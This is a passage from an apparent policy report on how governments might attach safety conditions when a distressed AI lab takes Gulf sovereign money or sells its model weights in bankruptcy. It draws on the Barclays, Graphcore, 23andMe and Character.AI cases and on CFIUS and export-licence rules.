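Six weeks later, Anthropic named the QIA as a "significant" investor in a round that valued the lab at $183 billion. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Stake Propels Qatar's $524 Billion Fund Deeper Into AI* (2025) called Middle Eastern sovereign wealth a source of capital that Anthropic had ignored. MGX and the QIA joined the next two rounds, and MGX bought more shares when the company went public in November 2026.

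There is no public sign that Anthropic gave either fund a board seat or a say in its safety policy, but that is weak evidence about a distressed lab. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October, and many other investors wanted its shares. Amodei's plan to hold firm would be much harder to carry out with six weeks of cash left.

### How Barclays avoided the British state

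In October 2008, British officials wanted the large banks to hold more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses. The government put capital into Royal Bank of Scotland, Lloyds and HBOS. In return, the banks accepted limits on dividends and directors' bonuses, agreed to keep lending to homeowners and small firms, and gave the government a say over new directors.

Barclays had to raise £6.5 billion. *PCP v Barclays Judgment* (Waksman, 2021), a High Court ruling, recounts that the bank's leaders thought a bailout would end its autonomy and quite possibly its existence in its current form. Barclays was stronger than the banks the government rescued, so the regulator gave it until the following March to find the money privately. It had already raised £4.5 billion in June, including £2 billion from Qatar.

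On October 31, Barclays announced a deal with investors from Qatar and Abu Dhabi. After a late change to let existing shareholders buy more, Qatari investors put in £2.05 billion and the Abu Dhabi side £3.25 billion. Barclays said in the announcement that the Abu Dhabi money represented the interests of Sheikh Mansour, a member of the ruling family. By the time the deal closed, the International Petroleum Investment Company (IPIC), a state-owned company he chaired, had taken over the investment. The terms gave Qatar 15.5% of the bank and the Abu Dhabi side 16.3%.

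| What the Gulf investors received | Terms |
|---|---|
| Interest | 14% a year until 2019 on £2.5bn of securities |
| Cheap shares | £2.8bn of notes converting at 22.5% below the market price |
| Warrants | Five-year rights to buy more shares at the pre-deal price |
| Commissions | £62m for Qatar, £110m for the Abu Dhabi side |
| "Arrangement fee" | £66m for Qatar |
| "Advisory services" | £280m for Qatar, on top of £42m agreed in June |

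At the market price just before the deal, the discount on the notes was worth about £0.8 billion, and the October fees added £518 million. Together they equal about a quarter of the £5.3 billion raised, not counting interest or warrants. Barclays also paid a higher interest rate than the 12% that the other banks paid on the British government's preference shares. IPIC sold its investment in June 2009 at a profit of £1.3 billion, or 40% in seven months.

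The bank spent the next 16 years in disputes over what it had told people about these payments. The Serious Fraud Office charged Barclays and four former executives with conspiracy to defraud. Judges dismissed the charges against the bank and its former chief executive, and a jury acquitted the other three men in February 2020.

Amanda Staveley, the financier whose firm PCP had brought in Sheikh Mansour, sued Barclays for up to £1.6 billion, arguing that it had falsely promised her the same deal as Qatar. She later reduced the claim to £660 million. The judge agreed that a senior Barclays banker had knowingly misled her, and found that Qatar's deal also included a $3 billion loan from the bank (Waksman, 2021, *PCP v Barclays Summary*). But he awarded no damages, because PCP could not have raised the debt it needed to keep its role. Staveley then failed to get permission to appeal (City AM,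 *Amanda Staveley’s appeal refused in Barclays ‘lifeline loan’ case*).

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) pursued Barclays for not telling shareholders about the advisory agreements. It found that the bank had based the £322 million on what Qatar demanded for investing, not on the value of any advice. The FCA announced that Barclays dropped its appeal in 2024 and paid £40 million, but RTÉ reported that the bank said it did not accept the findings.

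Barclays therefore paid heavily to avoid the state's terms. Its shareholders bore most of the cost, while its managers had the most to lose from a bailout. An AI lab's managers might make the same choice even if the state's offer were cheaper. Shareholders may agree, as they did at Barclays, where 87% of the votes cast were in favor.

By raising money from Gulf investors instead of the government, Barclays still met the regulator's requirement to raise £6.5 billion. But the government lost the chance to set terms on lending, dividends and pay, which it could get only from a bank that took public capital. AI labs have no equivalent capital requirement, so a similar deal today would leave officials with less leverage.

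### How CFIUS reviews a foreign stake

In the United States, foreign money can bring the government back into the negotiation. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs, examines foreign investments for risks to national security. It first asks whether the investor could control the US business. An investor can have control without a majority of the shares, because the right to veto either a sale of the company or its choice of chief executive may be enough.

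A 2018 law also lets CFIUS review smaller stakes, with no minimum percentage, in businesses that deal with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data. The committee can act if the investor gets a board or observer seat, access to nonpublic technical information, or a part in important decisions about the technology or data.

An AI lab does not automatically count as such a business. "Critical technology" mostly means technology subject to export controls, which do not clearly cover every lab's models. A lab with a popular chatbot might qualify through its data instead, for example if it held identifiable health information on more than a million people.

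A sovereign investor that wants only a financial return can usually avoid review by taking none of these rights. The nonvoting Anthropic shares that Mubadala's company bought from FTX probably gave CFIUS little to review. The law also exempts a foreign state that invests through a fund, if an American manager runs the fund and the state cannot control its decisions or see the lab's technical information.

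Most filings are voluntary, but CFIUS can examine a deal that nobody filed, even years later. Filing is mandatory in some cases, including when a foreign state has a large interest in an investor buying at least 25% of the votes in a sensitive business. The parties can submit a short declaration, which the committee assesses in 30 days, or a full notice, which starts a 45-day review. That review can lead to a 45-day investigation and then 15 days for the president to decide. The full process can take up to 105 days, plus the weeks the parties spend preparing the notice.

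A lab with six weeks of cash would need a bridge loan, and a foreign state can usually provide one because the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) does not treat an ordinary loan as an investment. If the lab is already close to default, however, CFIUS can consider whether the lender might end up in control. A sovereign loan to a failing lab could well fall under this exception.

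When CFIUS finds a risk, it can negotiate a mitigation agreement, in which the parties accept conditions in return for approval. The conditions might bar foreign staff from certain data, or require American directors or an outside monitor. CFIUS can fine companies that breach these agreements, and in 2024 it disclosed a $60 million penalty against T-Mobile, whose majority owner is German. If no agreement is possible, the president can block the deal or order the investor to sell. In 2023, CFIUS reportedly made a venture fund backed by Saudi Aramco sell its shares in Rain AI, a chip startup that Sam Altman had also funded.

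The Trump administration wants to speed up approval for friendly investors. A February 2025 presidential memorandum promised a "fast-track" process for investors from allied countries, with faster approval for those that kept more distance from China and other adversaries. The Treasury then began developing a Known Investor program, which would collect information from repeat investors before they had a deal to file.

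The same memorandum said mitigation agreements should consist of specific actions that companies can finish within a set time, instead of open-ended duties. That change would matter more for safety than the faster timetable. A duty to test every future model or report every serious incident has no natural end date, so it is the kind of condition the administration wants to avoid.

### Chips and weights

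Export licenses give Washington leverage over the funders. Since 2023, US companies have needed a license to ship the most advanced AI chips to the UAE, Saudi Arabia or Qatar. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. G42 helped found MGX, and Humain is itself an investor. Both want far more chips. Humain alone is aiming for 3 gigawatts of data centers by 2030.

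The law gives the Commerce Department wide discretion over chip export licenses, and courts have little power to review its decisions. An official could suggest that the next license would be easier to grant if a Gulf fund's rescue of an American lab included money for outside testing. The fund might agree, because the testing would cost it far less than losing access to the chips.

So far, Washington has used this leverage mainly against China. Before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, the Emirati company agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems, and the two companies gave both governments security assurances. Officials are not known to have used a chip license to get safety testing at a lab the license holder funded.

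The US government also wants the Gulf's money, which weakens any threat to withhold chips. When Trump visited Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the UAE committed to financing American data centers at least as large as those it would build at home. Private interests are also involved. That year, MGX invested $2 billion in the crypto exchange Binance using a digital currency issued by a company partly owned by the Trump family, which critics called a conflict of interest. An administration with these stakes in the relationship may be reluctant to delay a chip license over model testing.

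The rules on weights are much less settled. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the first export controls on model weights, which covered unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and would rescind it.

The US government has since acted without a general rule of that kind. A federal order in June 2026 affected Anthropic's models, and Fortune (2026) reported concerns that a similar order could cost OpenAI billions in revenue and push foreign customers toward models from their own countries. Such an order can apply to a lab regardless of who owns it, but because it works by restricting access to a model, it is a blunt way to obtain something as specific as a testing program.

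Chip licenses may protect model weights better than rules on the weights themselves. If an American lab runs a model in an Abu Dhabi data center, a copy of the weights has to be there. The license for the data center's chips can require guards, access controls and inspections. Those conditions would stay in place even if the lab changed owners.

### Graphcore and the British screening law

Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 has fewer gaps. Anyone acquiring more than 25% of a company in one of 17 sensitive areas, including AI and computing hardware, must first get the government's approval. The law applies to British buyers as well as foreign ones, and a deal that closes without approval is void. Ministers have 30 working days for a first review and can extend it if they see a possible risk.

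Graphcore, a Bristol company that designed AI chips to compete with Nvidia's, shows how such a law works when a company is struggling. Investors valued it at $2.8 billion in 2020. In 2022 it had revenue of $2.7 million and lost $205 million, and it warned in its accounts that it would need new money. Its chief executive urged the government to set aside part of a new national supercomputer's budget for British chips, but the government gave the largest contract to a project that used Nvidia chips.

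In July 2024, the Japanese technology group SoftBank bought Graphcore for a reported price of about $600 million, less than investors had put in. SoftBank is a listed company, not a sovereign investor, but a sovereign fund buying all of Graphcore would have faced the same law. The government must publish a notice when it imposes conditions, and it appears to have published none for this sale.

Ministers could therefore have blocked the sale of Graphcore, one of Britain's best-known AI companies, but they seem to have asked for nothing in return for approving it. This was probably reasonable. SoftBank already owned Arm, a much more important British chip designer, and Japan is an ally. Graphcore had no other obvious rescuer, so a tough condition might have led it to close. But even a strong screening law may not lead to any conditions when the buyer is friendly and the company is weak.

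### What an investing state may want

The simplest reason for Gulf states to invest in AI labs is profit, and MGX has made plenty. Gulf states also want an AI industry when oil revenue declines, and their deals with labs often come with data centers. MGX invested in OpenAI while G42 was working with the lab on a large data center in the UAE (The National, 2026). Humain agreed to set aside at least 50 megawatts of computing capacity for Cohere, a Canadian lab (Zawya, *Saudi Arabia's Humain, Canada's Cohere to work together on AI compute*). Together AI, an American company that rents out computing power for AI, is opening an office in Abu Dhabi as it explores investments there with Mubadala (Khan, 2026, *Mubadala ties up with US firm Together AI for UAE investment opportunities*).

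A sovereign investor with its own computing capacity is unusually well placed to help a distressed lab, because compute is often the lab's largest bill and the investor could supply it directly instead of paying someone else for it. The lab's home government would then find it harder to oversee the lab, because part of the training might happen in a country its inspectors had no right to enter.

Gulf states also value their ties with Washington. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO*, reported that Anthropic's listing coincided with a visit by an Emirati delegation seeking closer links with American companies. A fund that saves an American lab from collapse would earn goodwill that the UAE could use to ask for more chips. In that case the American government would be giving something in return for the rescue, on terms set by the foreign state.

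A sovereign investor could in principle favor safety. MGX said that its money for Anthropic would support "continued investment in safety and interpretability research". That statement is weak evidence of its intentions, but MGX also owns parts of three rival labs. If one lab delays a model for testing and loses customers to the others, MGX would recover some of the loss through its other holdings, so it has less reason to oppose testing than an investor in a single lab. No public evidence suggests that it has pressed any of the three to test more.

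### What the veto is worth

The earlier bargaining example gives a rough idea of how much government leverage a veto could restore. With a private offer of $7 billion, the lab's owners would accept safety conditions costing at most $5 billion. If the offer came from a Gulf fund, it might fail national security review, leaving the owners with the $1 billion from liquidation. With a 20% chance of failure, the offer is worth $5.8 billion on average, so the owners would accept conditions costing up to $6.2 billion. If they were sure the government would block the offer, the ceiling would return to $11 billion.

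The fund can reduce that risk by taking fewer rights. If it accepts nonvoting shares and receives no technical information, CFIUS may have no power to review the deal, and the ceiling falls back to $5 billion. The government then has no more leverage than if a Californian venture fund had supplied the money.

The law also limits what officials can ask for in return for approval, because a CFIUS condition has to address a national security risk that the investment itself creates. The committee could require a lab to keep its weights in the United States, bar the fund's staff from its research, or report any attempt by the fund to get technical information. Protecting the weights would improve safety. But a model that could help someone design a biological weapon would be just as dangerous if all the lab's shareholders were American, so a foreign investment is a weak legal basis for requiring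 outside testing of the model.

A veto also works best when the government can offer its own money. If officials block a Gulf investment and have no alternative, the lab may close, and everyone in the negotiation knows it. An administration that had promised never to bail out an AI company would struggle to make a threat to block the deal believable. British law partly addresses this problem. When ministers block a deal or attach conditions to it under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, they can give the company financial help with the Treasury's consent.

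## What can be sold in Chapter 11, and who can attach conditions?

A lab that cannot find an investor, or a buyer willing to take on its debts, can file for Chapter 11 bankruptcy and sell its assets. Unlike a license-and-hire deal, the sale takes place in open court, so officials learn of it while they can still act. But the judge mainly considers whether the sale is good for creditors, and the process may take only two or three months.

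Morgan Lewis' *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI* (2026) reports virtually no cases that offer guidance on how bankruptcy law applies to AI. The best-known case, Builder.ai, was mostly about allegations that the company had exaggerated its AI. Lawyers' views on selling weights are therefore largely predictions from older cases about software and patents.

### From petition to closing

Suppose a lab owns its models' weights and rents its compute from a cloud company. It has licensed a publisher's news archive for training, and it stores millions of users' conversations. It owes $5 billion, including $1 billion to a bank with a lien on all the lab's assets. The lien entitles the bank to repayment from those assets before other creditors.

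The case begins when the lab files a petition with a bankruptcy court. Everything the lab owns then becomes part of the "estate", the pool of property available to creditors. The managers usually stay in charge, according to the U.S. Courts' guide *Chapter 11*, but they now have a legal duty to protect that property for the creditors. A court appoints an outside trustee only in rare cases, for reasons such as fraud or gross mismanagement.

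Filing triggers the automatic stay, which stops creditors from suing over old debts or seizing property. For example, a cloud company cannot take the lab's files over a bill left unpaid before the filing. The lab must still pay for any computing it uses after filing, so it usually needs a new loan. To attract a lender, the court can promise repayment ahead of the existing unsecured creditors or grant a lien. Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues warn in *AI Assets in Bankruptcy* that a lab may still struggle to borrow if nobody is sure what it owns.

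The lab then asks the judge to approve rules and deadlines for an auction. It often signs a deal with one bidder beforehand. This "stalking horse" sets a minimum price and typically receives a breakup fee if someone else wins. If a software company opens at $2 billion with a 3% fee, a rival has to offer more than $2.06 billion to leave creditors better off. The bank can "credit bid", using the $1 billion the lab owes it in place of cash. Foreign bidders may need CFIUS approval or export licenses.

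After the auction, the judge holds a hearing on the winning bid. When a company wants to sell quickly, perhaps the most important factor judges consider is whether the asset is losing value, according to *Credit Bidding in § 363 Sales in Bankruptcy*. Model weights are nearly always losing value, so a lab should find a quick sale easy to justify.

The buyer normally has to wait 14 days after the judge's order before closing, though the judge can shorten this wait. Once a buyer acting in good faith has closed, an appeal cannot undo the sale unless a court paused it first. An official who objects may therefore have less than two weeks to obtain a pause.

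### What the lab can sell

**Weights.** The lab's weights belong to the bankruptcy estate, which can sell them. The law probably protects them as trade secrets, according to Baker Donelson's *Bankruptcy Issues Raised by Generative AI*, but only if the lab took reasonable steps to keep them secret. A failing lab may already have cut its security staff, which could weaken that protection. If the lab has published the weights, a buyer gets little that others don't already have.

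A buyer may also have to share the model. Section 365(n) of the bankruptcy law lets a company that licenses a trade secret from a bankrupt owner keep using it, even if the owner abandons the license agreement. Baker Donelson thinks this covers licensed weights and that the right generally survives a sale. Section 365(n) would probably protect Microsoft's license to OpenAI's models.

**Licensed data.** Section 365 lets a bankrupt company keep or transfer useful contracts and abandon bad ones. The company can usually ignore a clause that forbids a transfer, but nonexclusive copyright and patent licenses are an exception, so the lab generally cannot transfer its news license to a buyer without the publisher's consent. In courts that follow the strictest test, including those in Delaware and California, the lab may need consent even to keep the license.

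Spencer Fane's *The New Distressed Asset* notes that no court has decided whether losing the license would make the weights of an already trained model unusable or whether the weights count as a separate asset. The publisher could use that uncertainty to demand payment from the buyer. A public body that had licensed copyrighted data to the lab could use the same veto to demand a safety condition.

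**Compute.** A buyer can usually take over the lab's cloud contract if someone pays the overdue bills and the buyer shows that it can pay future ones. A large technology company with its own data centers probably wouldn't want the contract. The lab would then reject it, and the cloud company would claim damages.

Those damages could sharply reduce what the other creditors recover. If the sale brings in $2 billion, the bank takes $1 billion and the remaining creditors share $1 billion against debts of $4 billion, or 25 cents on the dollar, before paying legal fees and repaying the new loan. If the cloud company adds a $3 billion claim, their recovery falls to about 14 cents. Creditors may therefore prefer a slightly lower bid from a company that keeps the contract.

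**User data.** If the lab's privacy policy forbids the transfer of personal data to unaffiliated companies, Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code requires the sale either to be consistent with the policy or to be reviewed by a consumer privacy ombudsman. The ombudsman is an independent expert who reports to the judge. Most companies' policies allow a transfer when the business is sold, but state or European privacy law may still restrict a buyer that wants to train a different model on users' conversations.

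### Free and clear of what?

Section 363 lets the lab sell assets "free and clear" of other people's interests in them if the sale meets one of five conditions. For example, the holder of the interest may agree, or the price may exceed the value of all the liens. If the lab sells its model weights this way, the buyer gets the weights and the creditors' claims attach to the sale proceeds instead.

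The buyer usually wouldn't take on the lab's voluntary safety promises either, as in other purchases of selected assets. A signed agreement with a government agency is stronger, but in bankruptcy the lab can reject it like any other contract. The agency could then claim damages, but it would have lost access to a model rather than money, so the claim might be worth almost nothing.

A license might protect an agency's access better than a promise would. If the lab had licensed the agency to run its weights for safety testing, Section 365(n) would probably let the agency continue after a sale. But that right would cover only the technology as it stood when the lab filed for bankruptcy, so the buyer could train a new model without giving the agency access.

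A free-and-clear order also has limits that help the public. It can protect the buyer from claims over what the lab did, but not over what the buyer does next. For example, Spencer Fane notes that if a model was trained on unlicensed work, copyright holders might be able to sue a buyer who puts it in a commercial product. Similarly, a buyer covered by a state safety law that requires developers to report serious incidents would still have to comply with it.

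### Who can speak for the public

| Who | What they can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Bankruptcy judge | Reject the sale or require changes | Has little power over the buyer after closing |
| US Trustee, a Justice Department official | Monitor the lab, appoint the ombudsman, ask for an outside trustee | Cannot veto a sale |
| Consumer privacy ombudsman | Investigate the sale of personal data and recommend safeguards | Has no veto, and no clear role in a sale of weights alone |
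| Regulators | Enforce safety and consumer laws during the case | Need a law to enforce |
| State attorneys general | Object in court, enforce state law, negotiate with the buyer | Cannot stop a lawful sale |

Regulators can keep regulating a company in Chapter 11 because the automatic stay has an exception for a government's "police and regulatory power". Courts ask whether the agency is protecting the public or trying to collect money for itself. The agency can usually pursue a case until a fine is imposed, but it must then wait with the other creditors to be paid.

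The exception can let a regulator revoke a bankrupt company's license to operate. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Bankruptcy And The Government As Regulator* lists a 1993 case in which a court upheld the aviation regulator's revocation of a bankrupt airline's operating certificate. Two years later, however, a bankruptcy court in Iowa held that the state needed permission before revoking a dog track's racing license, because the license was property of the estate. Congress widened the exception in 1998, and it now covers actions that take control of a bankrupt company's property.

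Congress made that change in a law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the organization that enforces the treaty now has the same exemption as a government agency. Congress could do the same for an international AI inspectorate if one existed. For now, a regulator could order a bankrupt lab to take a dangerous model offline only if some other law gave it that power.

### What 23andMe's customers got

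The 2025 sale of 23andMe, a DNA-testing company, is the best available test of whether officials can attach conditions to a bankruptcy sale of sensitive assets. Hackers obtained the personal data of about 7 million customers in 2023, and the resulting legal claims helped push the company into bankruptcy in March 2025. It still had about 13 million customers that June.

23andMe first argued that it did not need an ombudsman and offered to hire its own "data representative" instead. After federal and state officials objected, the company agreed to an ombudsman in April, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Agrees to Back a Privacy Advocate for Customer DNA Data* (2025). The US Trustee appointed Neil Richards, a law professor, to the role.

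Seven bidders took part in the May auction, which opened at $52 million. The drug company Regeneron won with a bid of $256 million. Then TTAM, a nonprofit that 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki had set up to buy the company, offered $305 million. The judge allowed a final round, and Regeneron did not raise its bid. More than 30 states and the District of Columbia had objected to a sale, mostly over privacy. Many settled or stopped resisting, but California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah continued to object.

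Richards recommended that 23andMe obtain each customer's express consent before transferring their data. As a fallback, he recommended that TTAM be allowed to take the data but not use it until the customer agreed. He also wanted TTAM to promise never to use the data against customers' best interests.

Judge Brian Walsh imposed none of these conditions. In *In re 23andMe Holding Co*, his opinion for the US Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri, he gave three reasons for refusing to require consent:

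- Customers would deal with the same business, staff and privacy policy as before, so the sale would barely affect their privacy.
- TTAM might refuse to close at the agreed price if it had to obtain consent from every customer.
- 23andMe could reach the same result through a full reorganization, which would need no consent but might cost creditors $20 million or more.

The judge also thought a duty to act in customers' best interests would be impractical because no institution existed to interpret or enforce it. He suggested that Richards take the idea to legislatures.

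Customers did get some protection, because TTAM agreed to it. TTAM promised to keep customers' right to delete their data, not share personal information with insurers, set up a privacy advisory board, and accept limits on future sales. Utah cited steps to protect customers' data when it decided not to appeal, according to the Utah Attorney General's *23andme consumer advisory*.

These promises probably constrained Wojcicki little, since she planned to run much the same business. TTAM also made the highest bid, so nobody had to choose between privacy and money. The choice would have been harder if a $305 million bid with weak protections had competed against a $256 million bid with strong ones, because creditors would have had a $49 million incentive to prefer the weaker protections.

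### Would a judge treat weights differently?

Walsh's first reason for refusing conditions would be weaker if a lab sold its weights to a company with poor security or no experience running large models, because such a sale could greatly change the risk to the public. His second reason would be just as strong, since a buyer could still back out of the deal. His worry about enforcement might matter less for testing, because a government agency could run the tests and report the results.

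Officials could borrow Richards's second option. A court could let the buyer take the weights but forbid it to release the model until outside experts had tested it. Walsh agreed that the equivalent rule for DNA data would protect people well, but he did not decide whether he had the power to impose it. A lab's creditors would certainly argue that a bankruptcy judge lacks that power.

His ruling on state law was more encouraging for governments. Walsh rejected 23andMe's argument that, because its own privacy policy allowed the sale, federal bankruptcy law let it ignore state restrictions on selling personal data. He observed that nothing in bankruptcy law suggests a company can ignore the usual rules on selling firearms, drugs or human organs merely because it is bankrupt. If a state restricted the sale of dangerous model weights, a bankrupt lab would probably have to comply.

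The states still lost, partly because of how 23andMe structured the deal. Their laws required consent before a company transferred genetic data to another party. 23andMe planned to move the data into a new subsidiary and then sell the subsidiary to TTAM. Walsh held that moving data within the company did not require consent, and that the state laws did not restrict who could own the subsidiary. A lab could use the same structure to avoid a law on transferring weights, unless the law also covered changes of ownership.

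### The government as lender

A government can ask for much more if it provides money. In April 2026, the Trump administration proposed lending $500 million to Spirit Airlines, which was in Chapter 11, in return for rights to buy up to 90% of the company (Bloomberg Law, *Spirit Confirms Talks for US Rescue as Creditors Fret Over Terms*, 2026). The loan would probably have kept Spirit running during the case and then become longer-term debt (ARY News, *Spirit Airlines in advanced talks on government financing, lawyer says*).

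The US government also lent to Chrysler and General Motors during their bankruptcies in 2009. Under the Chrysler deal, Fiat could earn an extra 5% of the company if Chrysler built a car in the United States that got 40 miles per gallon. That condition served a public goal and had little to do with repaying the loan. A lender to a lab could similarly require the lab to secure its weights better during the case and the eventual buyer to commit to testing.

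The government could demand more in return for a loan if no one else would lend. Suppose the invented lab needs $300 million to stay open for the ten weeks until the $2 billion sale closes. If it shut down immediately, its assets would bring in $300 million. With the loan, creditors would share $1.7 billion after repaying the lender, so they would be $1.4 billion better off. If the government is the only lender, they should accept conditions that reduce the sale price by nearly that much.

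Suppose a private lender offers the same $300 million at 14% a year, the rate 23andMe was paying. Ten weeks' interest comes to about $8 million. Even an interest-free government loan would save the creditors only that amount, so they would reject conditions that reduced the sale price by more than $8 million. The government could improve its offer by funding the lab beyond the sale, but that would be close to an ordinary rescue.

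Officials also need legal authority to lend. To lend to Spirit, the administration considered using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that allows loans for goods and services critical to national defense, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Considers Using Defense Production Act for Spirit Bailout* (2026). A frontier lab would probably fit that law better than a budget airline.

### The government as bidder

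A government could also buy the weights at the auction and resell them with conditions. Suppose it beats the software company's $2 billion bid with $2.1 billion. It then sells the lab's assets to that company for only $1.8 billion, because the company expects to spend $200 million on the testing the government now requires. The public pays $300 million for the testing program and does not take on the lab's $5 billion of debt.

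The example is optimistic. Other bidders could push up the price. The software company might offer less than $1.8 billion because it would know that the government did not want to run an AI lab. The government would also have to keep the weights secure and retain enough staff to make the weights worth buying.

It would be risky for officials to try to save money by promising not to bid if the software company agrees to testing. Bankruptcy law lets the estate cancel a sale if an agreement among potential bidders controlled the price, and creditors could argue that the promise did. It would be safer to ask the judge to put the testing requirement in the auction rules, where every bidder would see it. Creditors would probably object to that too, because bidders would offer less.

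### Fast sales and extra copies

23andMe's case took about three months from filing to approval. The ombudsman had roughly six weeks to produce his report, and creditors and states had more than three weeks to study the auction results. A lab's creditors would want to move faster. If model weights worth $2 billion lost 5% of their value each week, they would be worth about $1.2 billion after ten weeks.

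At that rate, pausing the sale for two weeks of safety testing would cost creditors about $195 million. Testing the model during the auction would avoid most of that cost, but officials would need to have evaluators ready before the lab filed and ask for access in the first few days.

Copying is a harder problem because creditors might make more money by selling the weights several times. For example, the estate would receive $3 billion if five companies each paid $600 million for a nonexclusive copy, but $2 billion if one company paid that much for exclusive ownership. Competition authorities might like this too, since five companies could then offer the model. But all five would have to protect the weights from theft, and a safety condition would have to bind each of them.

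Even a sale to one buyer can leave copies on the cloud company's machines or in the lab's backups. The judge can order the lab to delete them, but the lab may have almost no technical staff left to do so after closing.

Creditors have a strong reason to prevent theft before the sale, because few bidders would pay $2 billion for weights that anyone could download. They may therefore support officials who ask for guards, access logs and limits on what bidders can inspect. They are less likely to support these measures for an older model that nobody wants to buy, even if a thief could still do harm with it.

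## What did the states obtain in the Character.AI bankruptcy?

In the fall of 2026, more than 40 attorneys general tried to attach conditions to the bankruptcy sale of Character.AI, the chatbot company whose founders had returned to Google in 2024. They had laws to enforce but offered no money. By December 6, the day before the sale hearing was due to start, the court had a privacy expert to advise it, and the company had announced that the buyer would not receive minors' accounts. The deal still included the AI models and adult users' conversations.

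### An app without a buyer

Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, filed for Chapter 11 in Delaware on October 12. The case, No. 26-11603, went to Judge Brendan Shannon. The company cited high costs and potential litigation, according to *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026) by Bot Mutiny, a website that follows the case. More than 20 million people used the app each month, and every conversation cost money to run.

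Lawsuits against Character.AI had been accumulating for two years. In January 2026 Kentucky accused the company of preying on children and leading them to self-harm, in the first chatbot-harm case by a state, according to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids’ Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026). Pennsylvania sued under its Medical Practice Act, which forbids anyone without a license to pose as a medical professional. Jones (2026) reports in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that the Florida mother who had sued over her son's suicide reached a settlement, and that her case ended in October.

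Disney was the first bidder to come forward. On October 13 it agreed to pay $20 million for a permanent, nonexclusive license to some of Character.AI's technology and for certain claims the company held, becoming the stalking horse bidder for those assets. The two companies had already signed a transition services agreement on September 18, according to a court notice that Character.AI reproduced in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

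Disney's bid left out the app, the brand and the user base. Without another buyer, the app would probably have had to close. The company therefore ran two sale processes, one for Disney's license and one for everything else.

### Two days after the petition

On October 14, 39 states and the District of Columbia filed a notice warning that any sale would have to address "outstanding regulatory, safety, and privacy issues". They did not object yet but reserved the right to do so. In *Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Protect Kids and Consumers* (Nguyen, 2026), Oregon's attorney general said he wanted to keep the company accountable and stop it from using bankruptcy to sell highly personal information. The coalition had bankruptcy lawyers from the National Association of Attorneys General, so it did not have to find its own in a hurry.

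A notice like this takes little effort, and it can affect a sale before anyone bids. A buyer who expects trouble from 40 attorneys general will either offer less or plan to comply.

In October the states also set nine conditions for anyone acquiring the platform and its users' data, and on October 23 they objected to the proposed bidding rules. Judge Shannon indicated at a hearing on October 30 that he would overrule the objections, and he approved the rules on November 4.

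The next day the company filed a template contract for bidders on the app. It contained none of the nine conditions, according to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. The template also excluded objections and investigations by attorneys general from its definition of a "material adverse effect", a serious setback that can let a buyer withdraw from the deal. Rijo points out that any protection for users now had to come from elsewhere, such as the judge's order approving a sale.

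### A one-day-old bidder

On November 14 the company chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC as the stalking-horse bidder for the app. The LLC had registered in Delaware the day before. It offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some liabilities, and it would receive a $350,000 breakup fee if another bidder won.

The signed contract followed on November 16. According to *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026), the contract includes several promises from Character.AI to the buyer about user consent, age checks and its dealings with state officials, but those promises lapse when the sale closes. The buyer promised nothing about privacy or safety after the closing.

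The contract also requires a court order that lets chats and account data move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties", protects the buyer from liability for users' earlier interactions with the chatbots, and imposes no obligation that the buyer has not accepted. In the 23andMe case, Judge Walsh worried that a buyer might refuse to close if he required consent from every customer. The Character.AI contract gives the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, grounds to refuse if the court requires such consent.

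Then the company asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer secret, arguing on November 19 that disclosure could expose the backer's investment strategy and hurt its ability to compete in AI (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). The states were suspicious of the bidder because the contract named no parent company or investors and allowed foreign investors whose names only Character.AI would learn. The contract also required the buyer to hire only one employee, Character.AI's top lawyer, although the company had told the court that the bidder had no ties to it.

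In the week before the auction, Judge Shannon approved Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder on the condition that the company name its backer. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*, reports that the backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. The US Trustee and the court's privacy ombudsman had also objected to the bidder but withdrew their objections once they knew who was behind it, according to Giella, in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*, while the states maintained theirs.

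The disclosure was a modest gain, and the states share the credit for it. Disclosing a buyer's name does not limit what the buyer can do with the data, but officials need the name to check the buyer's record or find out whether a foreign government has invested in it.

### An ombudsman with a wide brief

The states' clearest win was the appointment of a consumer privacy ombudsman. The court ordered the appointment at their urging, and the US Trustee appointed Lucy Thomson on November 18. Her review covers user accounts, chat data, sensitive personal information and "AI-related assets and platform operations", according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026), which cites North Carolina's attorney general.

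That wording matters for other AI bankruptcies because an ombudsman has no clear role in a sale of weights alone. The ombudsman here was appointed because of the personal data, and the court's order seems to let her examine the models as well. A lab with a popular chatbot would probably qualify for an ombudsman in the same way, but a lab that sold only to businesses and held little personal data might not.

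Thomson had to consider millions of conversations, and the models Character.AI may have trained on them, with 13 days before the auction and 19 before the hearing. Neil Richards had about six weeks to report on 23andMe, which held one kind of data.

### What the states wanted left out

The states filed their main objection on November 20, according to Jones's list of the filings, though some states' announcements give the date as November 23. By then the coalition had grown to 41 states and the District of Columbia, led by both Democrats and Republicans.

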